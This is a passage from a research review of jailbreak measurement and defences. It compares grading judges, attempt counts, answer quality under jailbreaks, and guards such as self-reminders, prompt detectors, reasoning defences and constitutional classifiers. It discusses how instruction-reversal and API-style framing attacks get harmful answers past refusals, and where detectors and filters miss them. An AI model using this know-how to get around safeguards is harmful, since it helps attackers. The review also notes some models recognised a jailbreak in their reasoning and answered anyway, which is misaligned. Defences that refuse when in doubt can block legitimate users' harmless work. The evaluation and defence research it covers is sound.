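Failure-First has proposed writing 50 harmful requests in both prose and fixed-format versions and testing both versions on the same five models. It predicts that the format will raise success rates by 15 to 30 points on models that are not already highly vulnerable. Fifty requests would probably be enough to detect a 30-point increase on one model, but not a 15-point one. For example, if the format turned refusals into answers on 20% of requests and answers into refusals on 5%, the test would need about 85 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point increase.

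That experiment would measure the effect of a format, but not the effect of telling a model that it is an API. To separate the two, a study would need four versions of each request: plain, with the API role alone, with the format alone, and with both. It would also need to compare a format that leaves room for a refusal with one that doesn't, since Usman's results suggest that this may matter more than the format itself.

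Tests of API-style or fixed-format framing should also run harmless requests through the same conditions, as in a test of reversal. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking for structured output substantially reduced the quality of open models' reasoning and writing, but had little or no effect on most recent closed models. A poor answer from an open model might therefore result from the format rather than from safety training.

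To test the claim about skill, researchers would also need to measure how well each model follows formats on harmless tasks, then check whether the better ones show a larger increase. Five models are too few for that comparison. Researchers would learn more by training copies of one model to different levels of format skill, leaving its safety training unchanged, and running the same requests on each copy.

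## Studies of the success rate itself

Grading explains some of the largest differences in the tests described so far. A gap between two Llama models mostly vanished under another judge, and two ways of grading GPT-5.2 gave results 42 points apart. Researchers who studied such effects directly found that the choice of judge, the number of attempts and an attack's settings can each change a success rate by tens of points. Some also asked whether the answers that count as successes are any good.

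### A reply that refuses and then answers

A reply to a reversal prompt can be hard to score because it can contain both a refusal and an answer. It can also contain a refusal and an enthusiastic promise to help, with no actual information. Such a reply still follows the prompt, because the literal opposite of declining to help is agreeing to help.

Suppose a tester sends 100 reversal prompts and has three judges grade the replies. A word-list judge rejects any reply that contains a stock refusal phrase. An added-text judge accepts any reply that contains something besides a refusal. A content judge accepts only real answers.

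| Reply | Number | Word list | Added text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal, then empty text | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Refusal, then a real answer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Direct answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counted as successes | 100 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

The true success rate is 30%. The word list misses two thirds of the real answers, and the added-text judge counts twice as many real answers as there are.

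Both crude judges could also miss a real improvement. If the developer retrained the model so that the 20 real answers after a refusal became empty promises, the true rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but the word-list judge would still report 10% and the added-text judge 60%. Even a judge that reports the correct rate can be wrong about every success. Before the retraining, a judge that accepted only the 30 empty replies would have done this.

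Judges can score harmless replies too high and harmful replies too low. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and scoring methods on four harmful replies and eight harmless ones for each harmful request. The harmless replies included refusals, off-topic text and empty promises to help. One judge had instructions to treat empty promises as safe, but still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. Another, on a scale of 1 to 5, gave an average of 4.01 to harmful replies that refused at first and then complied, but 4.66 to replies that merely repeated the request.

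Word lists did worst, with overall scores between 0 and 0.005 out of 1. Harmful answers often contain words from the lists, and about 15% of them contained the word "illegal". The best existing method scored 0.823 without using a language model. It measured how much of a harmful reference answer's wording appeared in the reply. This worked partly because an empty promise shares few words with a full answer, but the method requires a reference answer for every request.

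### Judges compared with people

An early attempt at a better judge was StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, paid five people to rate how fully each of 1,361 replies gave in to a harmful request. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated the human ratings by an average of 0.484. The researchers' own judge overstated them by 0.012. It asks a language model whether the reply refuses, and how specific and convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1:

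score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Phrase matching counted far too many successes in this study and too few in the invented batch. Most jailbreaks do not ask for a refusal, so phrase matching counts a reply without a refusal phrase as a success even if the reply is confused or empty. A successful reply to a reversal prompt usually contains a refusal phrase, so it is counted as a failure. A study that used a word list to compare reversal with other techniques would therefore tend to undercount successes for reversal and overcount them for the rest.

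The StrongREJECT formula may give too low a score to replies that both refuse and answer. Its "refused" term is either 0 or 1 and multiplies everything else, so a mixed reply that the judge marks as a refusal scores 0 however detailed the answer is. The judge is instructed to ignore disclaimers, and Yang and colleagues found that it scored replies that refused and then complied above off-topic ones, but they did not test reversal prompts separately.

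*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two datasets. Five of the judges are sets of instructions for a general-purpose language model, and Mu ran them all on the same model. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

The most accurate judge was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in the other. StrongREJECT's judge came second on both, at 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse.

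These percentages can make a judge look more accurate than it is. People had labelled only 73 of the 330 replies in the second dataset as successes, so a judge that labelled every reply a failure would have agreed with them 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge agreed 85.5% of the time. Its published scores are consistent with 55 successes correctly identified, 30 failures counted as successes and 18 successes missed. With those counts, it would report a success rate of 26%, close to the 22% that people found, even though 48 of its verdicts were wrong. The two kinds of error partly cancel out here, but they would not on a more resistant model, which would have fewer real successes to miss.

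Each dataset came from a team that also built one of the six judges. JADES may have had an advantage on its own team's data, but it also did best on the other dataset. The second dataset leaves out explicit refusals, so it probably contains few replies that refuse and then answer, which is a bigger limitation for studying reversal.

### One attack, two very different rates

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can change a result. They tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. Their judges were a keyword list, a trained classifier, and a larger language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

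One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded on 144 of 150 requests (96.0%) under the keyword list, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword list and the classifier, but last under the rubric. Under both the keyword list and the rubric, a request counted as a success if any of its four translated versions succeeded, so extra attempts do not explain the gap between those two results.

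The researchers then read the final replies from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of 50, it had only translated the request back into English, so the reply contained no refusal phrase but also no help. Souly and colleagues had found something similar two years earlier. They tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for translated requests to GPT-4 and got mostly vague or incoherent text.

Across all eight attacks, the success rate averaged 68.3% by keyword, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the rubric. No judge was the strictest for every attack. For an attack based on fictional scenes, the classifier counted no successes, while the rubric judge counted 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the rubric judge against independent human labels, so its figures can't be taken as the true rates either.

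### More attempts, more successes

When one success in several attempts is enough, the ASR depends heavily on how many attempts a study allows. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. The attack has not become any better.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect without using a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2-7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running open models. One attempt per request had produced no successes under any judge. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% by keyword, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the researchers also read the replies informally and estimated the success rate at about 42%.

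If all requests were equally likely to succeed and 42% succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, each attempt would have about a 0.5% chance of success. A test that tried each of the 50 requests once would then record no successes about three times in four. A baseline rate of zero may therefore only mean that the tester made too few attempts.

Judging errors build up in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as successes and its errors are independent. It will count at least one of 100 refusals as a success 87% of the time, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could get an ASR of 87%. The keyword result of 100% is probably due largely to such errors, because the replies included incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase.

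The number of attempts can also determine which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate of 64% under the rubric judge, compared with 32% for an attack based on fictional scenes. But the rewriting attack could produce up to 25 replies per request, while the fictional-scene attack produced only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies per request, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scene attack's rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

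A fair baseline gives the plain request as many attempts as the jailbreak. If a tester tries a reversal prompt five times and the plain request once, some of the difference in success rate will come from the four extra attempts.

### Reporting a spread

An attack with adjustable settings raises a similar problem, because researchers tend to publish the result for the best setting. In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argued that they should also report the average over all the settings they tried, and the share of requests that succeeded under at least one. They also proposed a measure of how untypical the best result is:

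sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

They tested two attacks on Mistral-7B with 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | Settings tried | Best setting | Mean | At least one setting | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rewriting | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Encoded requests | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |

The best success rate for encoded requests was about five times the average. A persistent attacker could exceed even that rate, because every request succeeded under at least one setting.

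The mean success rate depends on which settings the researchers include, and a few ineffective ones will lower it. Trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from repetition. Repeating the best setting 36 times would show how much.

The success rate of a reversal or API-style prompt depends mainly on its wording. The two simulated-program prompts in the 2023 ChatGPT test apparently had such different success rates that their average is a poor estimate of either.

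### The MLCommons benchmark

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is the largest recent attempt to control for these problems. The team sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to eight open-weight models. It then sent the same requests inside jailbreaks and scored both sets of replies by the same standard. The team calls the drop in the share of safe replies the resilience gap.

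The team chose requests that models usually refuse but sometimes answer. It tested about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 models, discarded any that fewer than two models answered unsafely, and ranked the rest by how many models answered safely. Two people picked the final set from the top of each list. For each jailbreak, the team compared the documented settings on three models and kept the most successful. The results are therefore closer to the best case than to the average that Maple and colleagues want researchers to report.

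The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies when the request came inside a jailbreak. The team could not tell whether these models recognised the jailbreak text and refused it, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in November 2023, whether they misunderstood the altered requests, or whether the judge failed to read the replies.

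The breakdown by type of attack bears more directly on reversal and API-style prompts.

| Type of attack | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 11.08% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Direct override, encoding and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |

The "wrappers and schemas" category is the closest match to API-style framing, because it includes prompts that ask for output in a structured container. Its rate is almost 22 points above the baseline. The rate for direct override is at most 4 points above the baseline, which fits the negligible effect that Niloy and Rahaman found. But the results cover only 11 attacks in seven categories, so each category's average is based on very few attacks. The team keeps the attacks secret to stop developers from training against them, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the schema prompts told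 the model it was an API. The published results also have no separate figure for prompts that reverse a refusal.

The scoring standard handles mixed replies better than a single verdict would. The judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe. A reply is therefore unsafe if it explains how to commit a crime, even while condemning it, or if it endorses the crime without explaining anything. This means that an unsafe reply on this benchmark is not necessarily useful to someone who wants to commit the crime.

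The judge made many errors when the team calibrated it on 859 replies with human labels. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the measured rate would then have been at least 37.9% even if the models had never given an unsafe reply, and it was 18.65%. The calibration replies all came from jailbreak prompts and may have been harder to judge than most.

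The judge's real error rate in the main run is therefore unknown, and its errors could affect the gap as well as the two rates. The team says replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge than replies to plain requests. If the judge wrongly flagged safe replies eight or nine points more often when they came from a jailbreak, that alone would produce a gap of 7.57 points. The human labels also have limits. Nine reviewers agreed well on an initial 40 replies, but one person labelled the rest.

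The team could not reproduce some of the success rates that the inventors of attacks had published, even after looking for the best settings. It does not say how many. It suggests that the original studies often used looser definitions of success, and that many tested older models or tuned the attack to one model. A high published rate may therefore be accurate for the original test without predicting how well the jailbreak works on a current model.

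### Whether the answers are any use

A judge can correctly find that a reply contains an answer without knowing whether the answer is right. The person asking needs both:

chance of a useful answer = chance of getting an answer × chance that the answer is correct

If a jailbreak gets an answer 90% of the time but only a tenth of those answers are correct, it is useful 9% of the time. A jailbreak with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% could be far more dangerous if it doesn't make the model's answers less accurate.

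Souly and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off in 2024. They tested 37 jailbreaks on harmful requests to a model without safety training and on general-knowledge questions to GPT-4o. Neither test was likely to cause refusals, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals on other models tended to produce the worst answers.

Harmful answers are hard to mark, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse harmless maths or biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to sound criminal. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only replies in which the model gave an answer:

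tax = (original accuracy − accuracy with the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The largest loss was 92%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, so the refusal training had not damaged the models' underlying ability. The size of the loss had no clear link to the success rate, and it was about as large on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about more capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five biology benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with the maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7%.

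| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Questions | Maths and biology | Biology |
| Refusals to overcome | Yes | No, the questions were harmless |
| Jailbreaks | Eight kinds, some of which rewrite or translate the question | 28 fixed templates, 19 of them with ciphers |
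| Accuracy | Only on replies with an answer | Best of ten ways of asking |

Differences in the type of jailbreak may explain much of the disagreement. The largest losses that Nikolić and colleagues found came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt. The researchers told that model not to change the question, but it may still have obscured or distorted it, and a more capable target model cannot recover lost information. A cipher keeps all the information but makes it harder to read, so a more capable model should do better. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy closely followed success at decoding.

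The studies also tested different models. The Llama models varied in size but belonged to one generation, while the Claude models varied in capability and came from a more recent period. Both studies tested an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, but Zhu and colleagues did not test attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt. Running these rewriting attacks on the newer Claude models would be the simplest way to separate the two explanations.

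Both studies used multiple-choice biology questions, where lucky guesses can make a loss look smaller than it is. On one set with four options per question, Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of a third. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.6 lost only about 3% of its advantage, so the gap between the two models is wider on this measure.

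One of the 28 jailbreaks is an instruction reversal prompt. The reported averages don't separate it from other jailbreaks, but it belongs to the group without ciphers. Zhu and colleagues found that role-play and injection jailbreaks in that group reduced performance by only single-digit percentages on models more capable than Haiku 4.5. If a reversal prompt gets a real answer from a capable model, the answer's quality is probably close to normal. The study doesn't show how often that happens, because the models had no reason to refuse its questions.

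Performance still fell on some tasks. On a benchmark about planning DNA cloning, Opus 4.6 fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, although the scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks with tools, nine jailbreaks cut the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Part of that loss came from forcing the model to work in cipher throughout, which a reversal or API-style prompt would not require.

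How well a jailbroken model still performs also matters more to the person asking than the percentage it lost. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks.

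## Trials of defences

Most of the success rates so far come from models with no protection beyond their own training. Developers can also screen the prompt, make the model reason before it answers, change the training, or check the reply as the model writes it. Any of these defences can also block harmless requests, and several trials did not measure how often this happened. There are no separate results for reversal or API-style prompts, but one trial tested a method closely related to reversal.

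### Reminders in the system prompt

A self-reminder is an instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. It adds only a few tokens to each request. Niloy and Rahaman tested a self-reminder and three other defences on two models, using ten role-play prompts and ten prompts that disguised the text of the request.

| Defence | ASR, Mistral-7B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts blocked |
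|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | – |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% | Not measured |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% | 0 of 10 |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% | 0 of 10 |

The reminder cut the number of successes from 10 to 2 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would rarely produce falls that large, but the scoring method might. Niloy and Rahaman scored this test only with their rule-based judge, which had misclassified many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successes in the main test. If the reminder made the model refuse in stock phrases that the judge could detect, the measured success rate would fall even if the model refused no more often than before. Niloy and Rahaman call the results provisional.

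The zeros in the last column are also weak evidence, because a filter that blocked a quarter of all harmless prompts would still let ten in a row through about 6% of the time.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit in *JailbreakRadar*, a comparison of attacks and defences on nine models. A self-reminder lowered the success rates of three popular hand-written prompts by only 4 to 8 percentage points. A reminder is one more instruction competing with those in the jailbreak prompt, so its effect probably depends on its wording and on how much weight the model gives to the system prompt.

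### Detectors that read the prompt

A detector is a guard classifier that reads the prompt before the main model does. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences, several of them detectors, against 16 attacks on 160 forbidden questions. The table shows their average results for the three hand-written prompts and for two adaptive attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. Meta makes both Prompt-Guard, a small detector, and Llama Guard 3, a larger guard classifier.

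| Defence | Hand-written prompts | Adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 64.5% |
| Self-reminder | 43.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.0% | 35.5% |
| Prompt-Guard | 0% | 57.5% |
| All eight defences together | 0% | 17.5% |

Prompt-Guard stopped all three hand-written prompts but hardly affected the rewriting attacks. Chu and colleagues attribute this to people reusing hand-written prompts with little change, so that a classifier can learn to recognise the text, while a rewriting attack produces new, natural-sounding text each time. Prompt-Guard also worked against automated attacks that start from hand-written prompts. It reduced the average success rate of one of them to zero from 87%, the highest of any attack without a defence.

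The hand-written prompts were only slightly more successful than the baseline to begin with, at 49% against 42%, and two of the three scored 43%. On the Llama 3 and 3.1 models, all three almost always failed, although the baseline was 39%. The baseline is high mostly because of milder topics, such as political campaigning. Models answered only 3% of plain questions about illegal activities.

Prompt-Guard's perfect score is also partly due to Chu and colleagues' choice of prompts. They took the three with the most votes on a public website, and Meta may well have trained the detector on those prompts or close copies. On the larger collection in *JailbreaksOverTime*, Prompt-Guard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks when set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

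By the same reasoning, a widely copied reversal or API-style prompt should be easy to stop, and a newly written one harder. This is an inference, because none of the three prompts relies mainly on either technique.

### Retraining detectors as prompts change

*JailbreaksOverTime* examines how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. When the researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

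They then retrained the detector every week, adding the latest prompts to its training data with labels from the current detector instead of humans. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 99.7% with it. Retraining with correct labels gave the same 99.7%, because the prompts changed slowly enough for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly.

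Self-labelling works only if the first detector is good. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelled detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector trained on that first week and never updated did slightly better, at 98.0%.

The retrained detector was also poor at recognising unfamiliar attacks. When tested on two automated attacks that were absent from its training data, it caught 10% and 14% of the attempts that produced harmful replies.

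The researchers designed a second method, active monitoring, for such cases. When a reply looks harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak text from the request and tries that text with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the text as a jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the same attempts. Its false positive rate was 1%, ten times that of the detector at its stricter setting. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts to new attacks.

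These results probably make detection look easier than it is. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing at random from only 76 distinct prompts and pairing them with different harmful requests, so a detector would process the same text many times. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak. In a million prompts, a detector with the best rates above would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and flag 999 harmless prompts, so about half of its alarms would be false.

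### Reasoning about what a request is for

Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, tested an attack that pairs a harmless request with a call for its opposite. The attack succeeded in 57% of attempts on five models, compared with 1% for plain harmful requests. This is the closest published test of an "opposite" request, although the prompt reverses a harmless request rather than a refusal.

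The researchers also designed two defences, both of which wrap the user's prompt in instructions to reason before answering. Neither requires any training.

The first, Intent-Aware CoT (chain of thought), tells the model to split the request into parts, check whether any part adds a harmful purpose to a safe one, and then consider direct and indirect harm. If the model finds a harmful purpose, it must refuse outright, without giving the opposing content or any explanation that could serve as guidance. It must check its answer against these rules before replying.

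The second, Reverse Thinking CoT, has the model split up the request in the same way, then work out how someone could misuse the reply it is about to give. If the reply could enable harm, the model must refuse, even if the request is worded innocently.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared these with seven existing defences, testing every model on 50 requests from each of three datasets. The averages below weight each model and dataset equally.

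| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| Filter for improbable text | 57.3% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 43.3% |
| Safety system prompt | 34.3% |
| Self-reminder | 31.6% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 29.3% |
| SafeDecoding (four open models) | 22.3% |
| SmoothLLM (four open models) | 10.2% |
| Intent-Aware CoT | 4.0% |
| Reverse Thinking CoT | 3.1% |

SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses its next token. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and goes by how the model responds to most of them. The researchers could not run either defence on GPT-4o, the one closed model, so the results for both should be compared with the undefended rate of 53.5% on the other four models. The filter for improbable text made no difference on any model or dataset, presumably because the attack uses ordinary sentences.

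The two reasoning defences cut the number of successful attacks from 430 of 750 attempts to 30 and 23, reductions of about 93% and 95%. The difference between 30 and 23 could easily be chance. Most of the remaining successes with Intent-Aware CoT were on Phi-3-mini, a small model, so defences that rely on reasoning may need a model that reasons well. Attacks on Phi-3-mini still succeeded 8% to 16% of the time, depending on the dataset.

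The main gap in the results is that they do not include how many harmless requests were refused. Both defences tell the model to refuse when in doubt, and the second tells it to refuse even if it can think only of an unlikely misuse. One of the three datasets, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts written to detect models that refuse too much, but the researchers used only its unsafe prompts. Requests that set a safe practice beside an unsafe one are common in teaching and security work, so the defences could block a considerable number of harmless requests.

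The defences also had an advantage, since their designers knew the attack and one set of instructions explicitly forbids opposing content. Sachdeva and colleagues do not report trying to adapt the attack to the defences. They did test the defences on other attacks, whose average success rate on Gemma-2-9B fell from about 14% to 2%. One exception was an attack that only hints at its request. Its success rate stayed at about 20% with Intent-Aware CoT and fell to 11% with Reverse Thinking CoT.

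Models that reason this way should detect instruction reversal more easily than a hint, because the harmful request is often stated openly. But some models in Failure-First's tests identified a jailbreak in their reasoning and still answered, so the explicit order to refuse may matter more than the analysis before it. A test could compare the two by adding only the analysis steps to one group of prompts and only the order to another.

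### Changes to training

Instructions wrapped around a prompt can conflict with what the user writes. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above text from documents or tools. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one.

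The instruction hierarchy applies most directly to instruction override, where a user claims authority that belongs to the developer. It is less suited to reversal and API-style prompts, since a user may legitimately ask for an opposite or for bare JSON. If the developer has set no rule about the harmful content, the user's request doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked instruction. The hierarchy should help more when the system prompt contains a self-reminder, because the model would then have such an instruction to follow.

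To address the shallowness they found in safety training, Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. A successful reversal prompt produces the opposite sequence, a refusal followed by harmful content. Training against such prompts would probably need examples in which the prompt asks for more after the refusal and the reply stays safe to the end.

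Developers may soon be able to produce such training methods quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training to reduce ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and refined the method using safety benchmark scores.

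The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The methods largely preserved the model's general capability, but this does not rule out an increase in refusals of harmless requests, which would need a separate test.

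### Why a reply filter has to read the content

A filter that checks the model's reply does not have to predict what a prompt will do. But if it only looks for refusal phrases, it would classify a reply that refuses and then answers as a refusal, as a word-list judge would, and deliver the answer to the user.

A filter that checks the content can also fail if it judges the text only as a whole. Sachdeva and colleagues had GPT-4 score GPT-4o's replies to their attack from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The average was about 1.5, although GPT-4's separate yes-or-no verdicts and a human reviewer had agreed that 73% were harmful. The replies mixed safe and harmful material, and GPT-4 often gave the whole reply a 1, so the researchers stopped relying on the scores.

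A filter can catch harmful instructions mixed with refusals and warnings by judging a reply on its worst part instead of its average. Suppose a filter splits a reply into ten segments and scores each for harm from 0 to 1. Seven segments of refusal and warnings score 0, and three segments of instructions score 0.9. If the filter blocks scores above 0.5, it would allow the reply based on the average of 0.27 but block it based on the highest score of 0.9.

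### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the most thoroughly tested guards of this kind. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what is allowed and forbidden, and uses it to generate artificial training examples. Anthropic says the first version had one classifier for the user's input and one for the model's output. According to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%.

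*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on that version, found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from real users, or about 19 conversations. It also found that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different requests.

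The output classifier read the reply without the prompt, so a harmful reply in disguised language could look harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It can stop the reply at any point, so it should still catch harmful content that follows an opening refusal.

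Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so the latest version works in two stages. The first is a simple probe on the main model's activations, which costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

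Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses a moving average of its recent scores so that a single odd token doesn't stop a reply. This average gives less and less weight to older tokens, so the effect of an opening refusal should soon fade.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make four versions of the system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

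| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few jailbreaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounty's payments and questions changed between tests. Stronger evidence of a gain is that testers found four jailbreaks of the first system that answered all eight questions at that level of detail,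 but found none for the latest version in about 1,700 hours of work.

The latest version refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 1 request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement may be much smaller than it looks. The average also doesn't show which users are most affected, and the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

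These results apply only to requests about such weapons. The classifiers' rules would not cover a reversal prompt about fraud or lock-picking, so the main model's training would have to stop it.

### Checks after the conversation and tests of the guards

Some systems look for misuse after the model has replied. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. It records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

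A false alarm here takes up a reviewer's time but does not deny the user an answer. However, the comparison is with another classifier, so it leaves out any jailbreaks that both systems missed. The jailbreak prompt is also still in the conversation when the model makes its assessment, and might influence the assessment too.

Any defence needs repeated testing by people or systems that adapt to it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier could still miss a different technique. Such testing is becoming easier to automate. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met its goal in October of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks of its classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together.

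Protection still varies widely between developers. The research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards on four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two held and the other two were broken for less than $300 each. Separately, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

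## Reports from deployed systems

Commercial models today usually have both safety training and guard classifiers. Outside researchers, developers, government institutes and bounty programmes have published results on such models since 2025, mostly for attacks that a program or an expert tailors to the target. Among these results, reversal and API-style framing appear only as parts of longer prompts, in one bounty report and one researcher's test of 23 models.

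### Automated attacks on three Claude models

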